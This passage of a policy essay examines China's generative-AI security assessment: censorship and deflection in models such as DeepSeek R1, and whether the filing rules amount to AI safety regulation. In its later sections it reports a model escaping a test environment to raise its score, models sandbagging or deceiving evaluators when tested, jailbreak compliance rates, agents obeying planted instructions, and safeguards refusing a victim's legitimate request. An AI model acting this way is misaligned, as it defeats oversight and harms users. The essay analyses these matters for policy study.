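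Counting refusals also misses other forms of control, such as deflecting a request or repeating the official position. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of answers deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) names censorship as a risk of DeepSeek's models in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It found that the models echoed inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

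### What causes the refusals

A refusal can have several causes. Censored training data may have left the model without the facts, its developer may have tuned it to decline, or a filter on the live service may have blocked the exchange. Some apparent refusals are not censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted some answers as refusals when the model could not identify the person. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on claims critical of China and found that a low compliance rate could reflect either caution about harmful propaganda or a filter that reacts to any mention of a sensitive topic.

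*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1, a model that anyone can download, censors political questions even when people run it on their own computers. A live filter therefore cannot be the whole explanation for R1's censorship. The researchers collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Such answers suit an assessment that tests the model without its filter and penalises refusals of ordinary questions about China, but this does not prove that DeepSeek designed them to pass it.

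Missing knowledge is not a full explanation either. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, R1's written reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than its final answer did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that outside developers have edited R1's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it answers political questions while largely keeping its other abilities. This would be hard to do if R1 lacked the facts.

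However, removing the refusals may not remove the official slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the detentions. But tests for *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance". These tests examined how models steer opinion, which may be more deeply embedded than refusals.

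Training data does have some effect, even on models from companies that never face a Chinese assessment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found differences between languages and between the models' regions of origin.

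Pan and Xu argue that training data cannot explain the whole gap. The models they tested refused more often in Chinese, but language made much less difference than country of origin. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general technical weakness as the cause. It is weaker evidence against censored training data as the cause, because Chinese censors remove sensitive material and leave the rest, so a model trained on what remains would show the same pattern.

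The place-name experiment is stronger evidence that the models do not simply lack information, since a model that can plan a petition for Canada has information about how petitions work. Liu and colleagues also had the Chinese models classify requests rather than carry them out. The three that completed the task classified political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could make a distinction that their refusals often did not reflect. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of training data, tuning and filters, and it does not show that regulation caused the behaviour.

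Of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM had by far the lowest refusal rate and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is weak evidence that the rules increased refusals, because it rests on a single model whose academic origins could also explain the difference. The CAC provided more direct evidence in its account of a campaign between April and July 2025, which Pan and Xu quote. It reported that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, while other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Regulatory pressure thus affected both training data and filters, though the account does not measure how much the models' answers changed.

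Officials can isolate a filter's effect more easily than outside researchers can, because their test accounts let them ask a model the same question with the filter on and off. Researchers can make a similar comparison only when a company releases its model's weights.

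## Whether this amounts to AI safety regulation

The security assessment measures what a model writes and what it refuses to write. Officials can call this safety regulation, since *anquan* means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" often refers to frontier risks, meaning severe risks from highly capable AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Disagreements about the Chinese rules sometimes come from these different definitions, so it helps to judge the rules against specific criteria.

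Laws elsewhere suggest what AI safety regulation might cover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares China's rules with those of the European Union, California and New York. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies four dangers: loss of control, harmful manipulation, sophisticated cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

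The table applies six criteria to the Interim Measures and the standards that support filing.

| Criterion | What the Chinese rules provide | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | The CAC reviews and tests public services that meet the public-opinion test | Yes, for those services |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None | No |
| Coverage of models used inside companies | Article 2 exempts them | No |
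| Independent evaluation | Officials run their own tests, but on content | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Providers report illegal content and illegal use | Partly |
| Power to stop a system | Officials can suspend a service offered to the public | Partly |

China does best on the first criterion, because a Chinese chatbot provider needs the CAC's acceptance before launching. The California and New York laws rely on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get state approval before launching a model.

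The second criterion is easy to confuse with content testing. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would probably fail a question in the Chinese assessment, because terrorism and violence are among the listed risks. A dangerous-capability test would measure how much the model helps a person carry out an attack, for example by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. A model can refuse every question in the assessment and still be able to help with an attack, and a user may get that help by rewording the request or retraining the model. The pass mark is also too lenient for this kind of danger, because it allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and a single correct answer about a pathogen could enable great harm.

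Officials describe a fuller system of independent evaluation than the one they have. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledges that compliance testing needs improvement. Wang says China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

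Article 14 requires incidents to be reported only if they involve something illegal. A model that copied itself to another server without generating illegal content might not trigger the duty, although this would be a serious incident by most definitions of AI safety. TC260's emergency response guidelines of September 2025 come closer to AI safety regulation. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and include AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. But they are only guidelines, and AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

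The power to stop a system is limited in practice as well as in law. Officials can suspend a chatbot, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and many leading Chinese models are available for download.

### The case that the rules are information control

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the legal scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang similarly find that the rules share an emphasis on content safety over other kinds of risk.

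The filing requirement supports this reading. Providers must file if their service could influence the public. A regulator mainly worried about dangerous capabilities would have based the requirement on something like training compute or capability test results.

Of the 31 risks in the assessment, 23 fall outside the category of core socialist values. They include discrimination, breaches of privacy and bad medical answers, which regulators in many countries also want to prevent. This is a fair objection to calling the rules nothing but censorship. However, it does little to show that the rules address frontier risks, because these 23 are ordinary harms to consumers, competitors and people whom a model describes.

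The exemption for internal use is harder to defend. Some of the incidents that most concern safety researchers happen during development, before a company offers the model to anyone. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a model that broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded on real outside systems to improve its test score. The Interim Measures would not apply to a Chinese laboratory where this happened unless the laboratory was also offering the model to the public. Other laws, such as those against hacking, might apply after the damage was done. The framework's safety guidelines for research and development are voluntary.

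Critics can also point out that the duties serve the state. Providers must report users' illegal activities and open their training data to inspectors, and the official concept of national security puts the Party's rule first. Even "controllability" is ambiguous in Chinese policy. It can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. In that speech, Xi made his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but one commentator in the *Forum* thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

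A rule with a political motive can still be useful for safety. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A government that cares above all about staying in power therefore has its own reason to prevent this. The motive matters more when political aims conflict with safety, for example if a company's incident report would embarrass officials.

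### The case that they are safety regulation, or a base for it

Zhang and colleagues make the fullest case for the rules as a base. They accept that the current measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. In their view the valuable part is the procedure: developers must already assess a model before release, document its training and submit it to the government. They propose two additions to the filing requirements:

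- a frontier safety policy, in which the developer names dangerous levels of capability in advance and commits to specific safeguards for each;
- a set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as those the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

The proposal needs no new agency or licensing system. It would also turn voluntary promises into duties, and companies have a poor record of acting voluntarily. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, none of them had done so, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Only three of the 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published the results of risk evaluations.

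The numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard measure the share of a model's answers that are acceptable under test, rather than its capabilities, so Zhang and colleagues also go too far in seeing them as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". The thresholds do show that Chinese regulators will set a pass mark and make companies meet it. That experience would help with other tests, but officials would still need specialists who can judge, say, whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Filing would also come too late for risks that arise during training or internal use, so the two additions would not address them.

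Article 19 also provides a basis for AI safety regulation, because it lets inspectors demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms. However, its list of what companies must explain does not mention the results of capability tests, so a company that had privately found its model to be dangerous would not clearly have to volunteer that finding.

The institutions can also respond to risks unrelated to content. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks for users, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned firms and government agencies. They were able to restrict internal use in this case because the state owns or runs these organisations. The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production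 data, a modest example of AI acting against its user's wishes. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260's report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though some of its measures, such as limits on autonomy, suggest concern about loss of control.

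Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive system spanning many agencies and industries, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Washington should lead the conversation on AI safety. They have a point about the Chinese system's breadth, but a broad system may still not test whether a model can help build a weapon.

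### The clause that disappeared

For a time, TC260's assessment criteria mentioned frontier risks. The *Basic Safety Requirements* of February 2024 told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, including AI that deceives humans or replicates itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, although it required providers to test their models with thousands of questions on other subjects.

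Zhang and colleagues cite the clause as a precedent for adding catastrophic risks to the assessment. They describe the document as a draft, but TC260 had published it as a finished text, so the precedent is somewhat stronger than they suggest. However, the 2025 national standard left the clause out, which weakens the precedent. When the final versions of China's first national AI security standards appeared, AI Safety in China observed that they continued to focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

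The omission did not remove any testing requirement, because none had existed. The drafters may have wanted a national standard to include only requirements that someone could check. By then TC260 could also address the subject in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Still, the effect was to move discussion of frontier risks from a document that companies follow to get a filing number to one they don't have to follow.

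### Frontier risks in voluntary documents

TC260 released the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), it was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote international consensus. This version already listed the spread of weapons knowledge and loss of human control as risks.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, went into more detail. It warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to address loss of control over AI. It also warned for the first time about the dangers of downloadable models, which criminals could use to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the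 remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop faster than humans can foresee or control. It lists models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also describes agents that launch cyberattacks unprompted while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 notes that some models deliberately perform worse or conceal what they have done once they detect a test, which threatens the validity of safety evaluations. The CAC's own pre-launch tests under the filing system would be vulnerable to the same behaviour.

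The third version of the framework still puts promoting AI innovation first. It also lists "certain countries" disrupting chip and software supplies as a safety risk, so it keeps the broad Chinese meaning of *anquan* while giving frontier risks much more space. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

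Several other documents now address related issues. Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks by a model's intelligence level, application and scale of use, and ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for it. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. AI Safety in China reports that the new tests cover self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes as the first to treat agents as a separate subject of governance. The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", which normally guide officials and industry without setting penalties.

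| Document | Date | Treatment of frontier risks | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Basic Safety Requirements* | February 2024 | A clause without a test | Not binding, but used in filing |
| Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Recognises weapons and loss of control | Voluntary |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Clause dropped | Recommended, but used in filing |
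| Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | More detail, with countermeasures | Voluntary |
| Risk-grading standard | Drafting call September 2025 | Would grade systems partly by intelligence | Draft |
| CAICT benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Tests for deception, loss of control and misuse | Voluntary |
| Agent policy | May 2026 | Treats agents as a separate subject | Policy guidance |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Adds deception of evaluators and autonomous attacks | Voluntary |

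Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They note that TC260 published a draft plan for standards only four months after the first framework, and that some of these standards soon took effect. But their example, the labelling of AI-generated content, is a rule about information. Two years after the first framework, the tests for deception and weapons misuse remain outside the filing requirements.

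Officials may not yet have decided how much weight to give these risks. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks the government has opened AI safety for discussion but hasn't settled on a position. According to AI Safety in China, a CAICT report gave loss of control only "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. That ranking is hard to reconcile with Framework 3.0, since some of the incidents it includes had already happened.

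### How Chinese models handle harmful requests

The filing system does not seem to make models safer in general, judging by how DeepSeek handled harmful requests outside politics in a 2025 evaluation by the US government's CAISI. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

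These results have limits. CAISI belongs to the government of China's main rival, the model dates from May 2025, and a company's live service may have filters that the model alone lacks. A comparison between countries cannot show what DeepSeek's model would have done without the Chinese rules. But the gap is very large, and it is consistent with an assessment that requires providers to test the model with prepared questions but not to try to defeat its safeguards.

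Chinese evaluators have found problems as well. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One concern was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Such indices can rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards do not weaken.

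Much still depends on the developer, as the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed making the model available for download because of its hacking ability. None of the 31 risks in the assessment covers that ability, so the filing tests would not have required the delay. Officials may have informally influenced the decision. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a willingness in China to slow model releases, but outsiders cannot check an informal request, and other companies cannot plan around it. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

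Hacking ability also makes refusal rates hard to interpret. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on US models blocked its requests for help. A test that counted refusals would have rated the US models as safer, even though the requests came from the victim.
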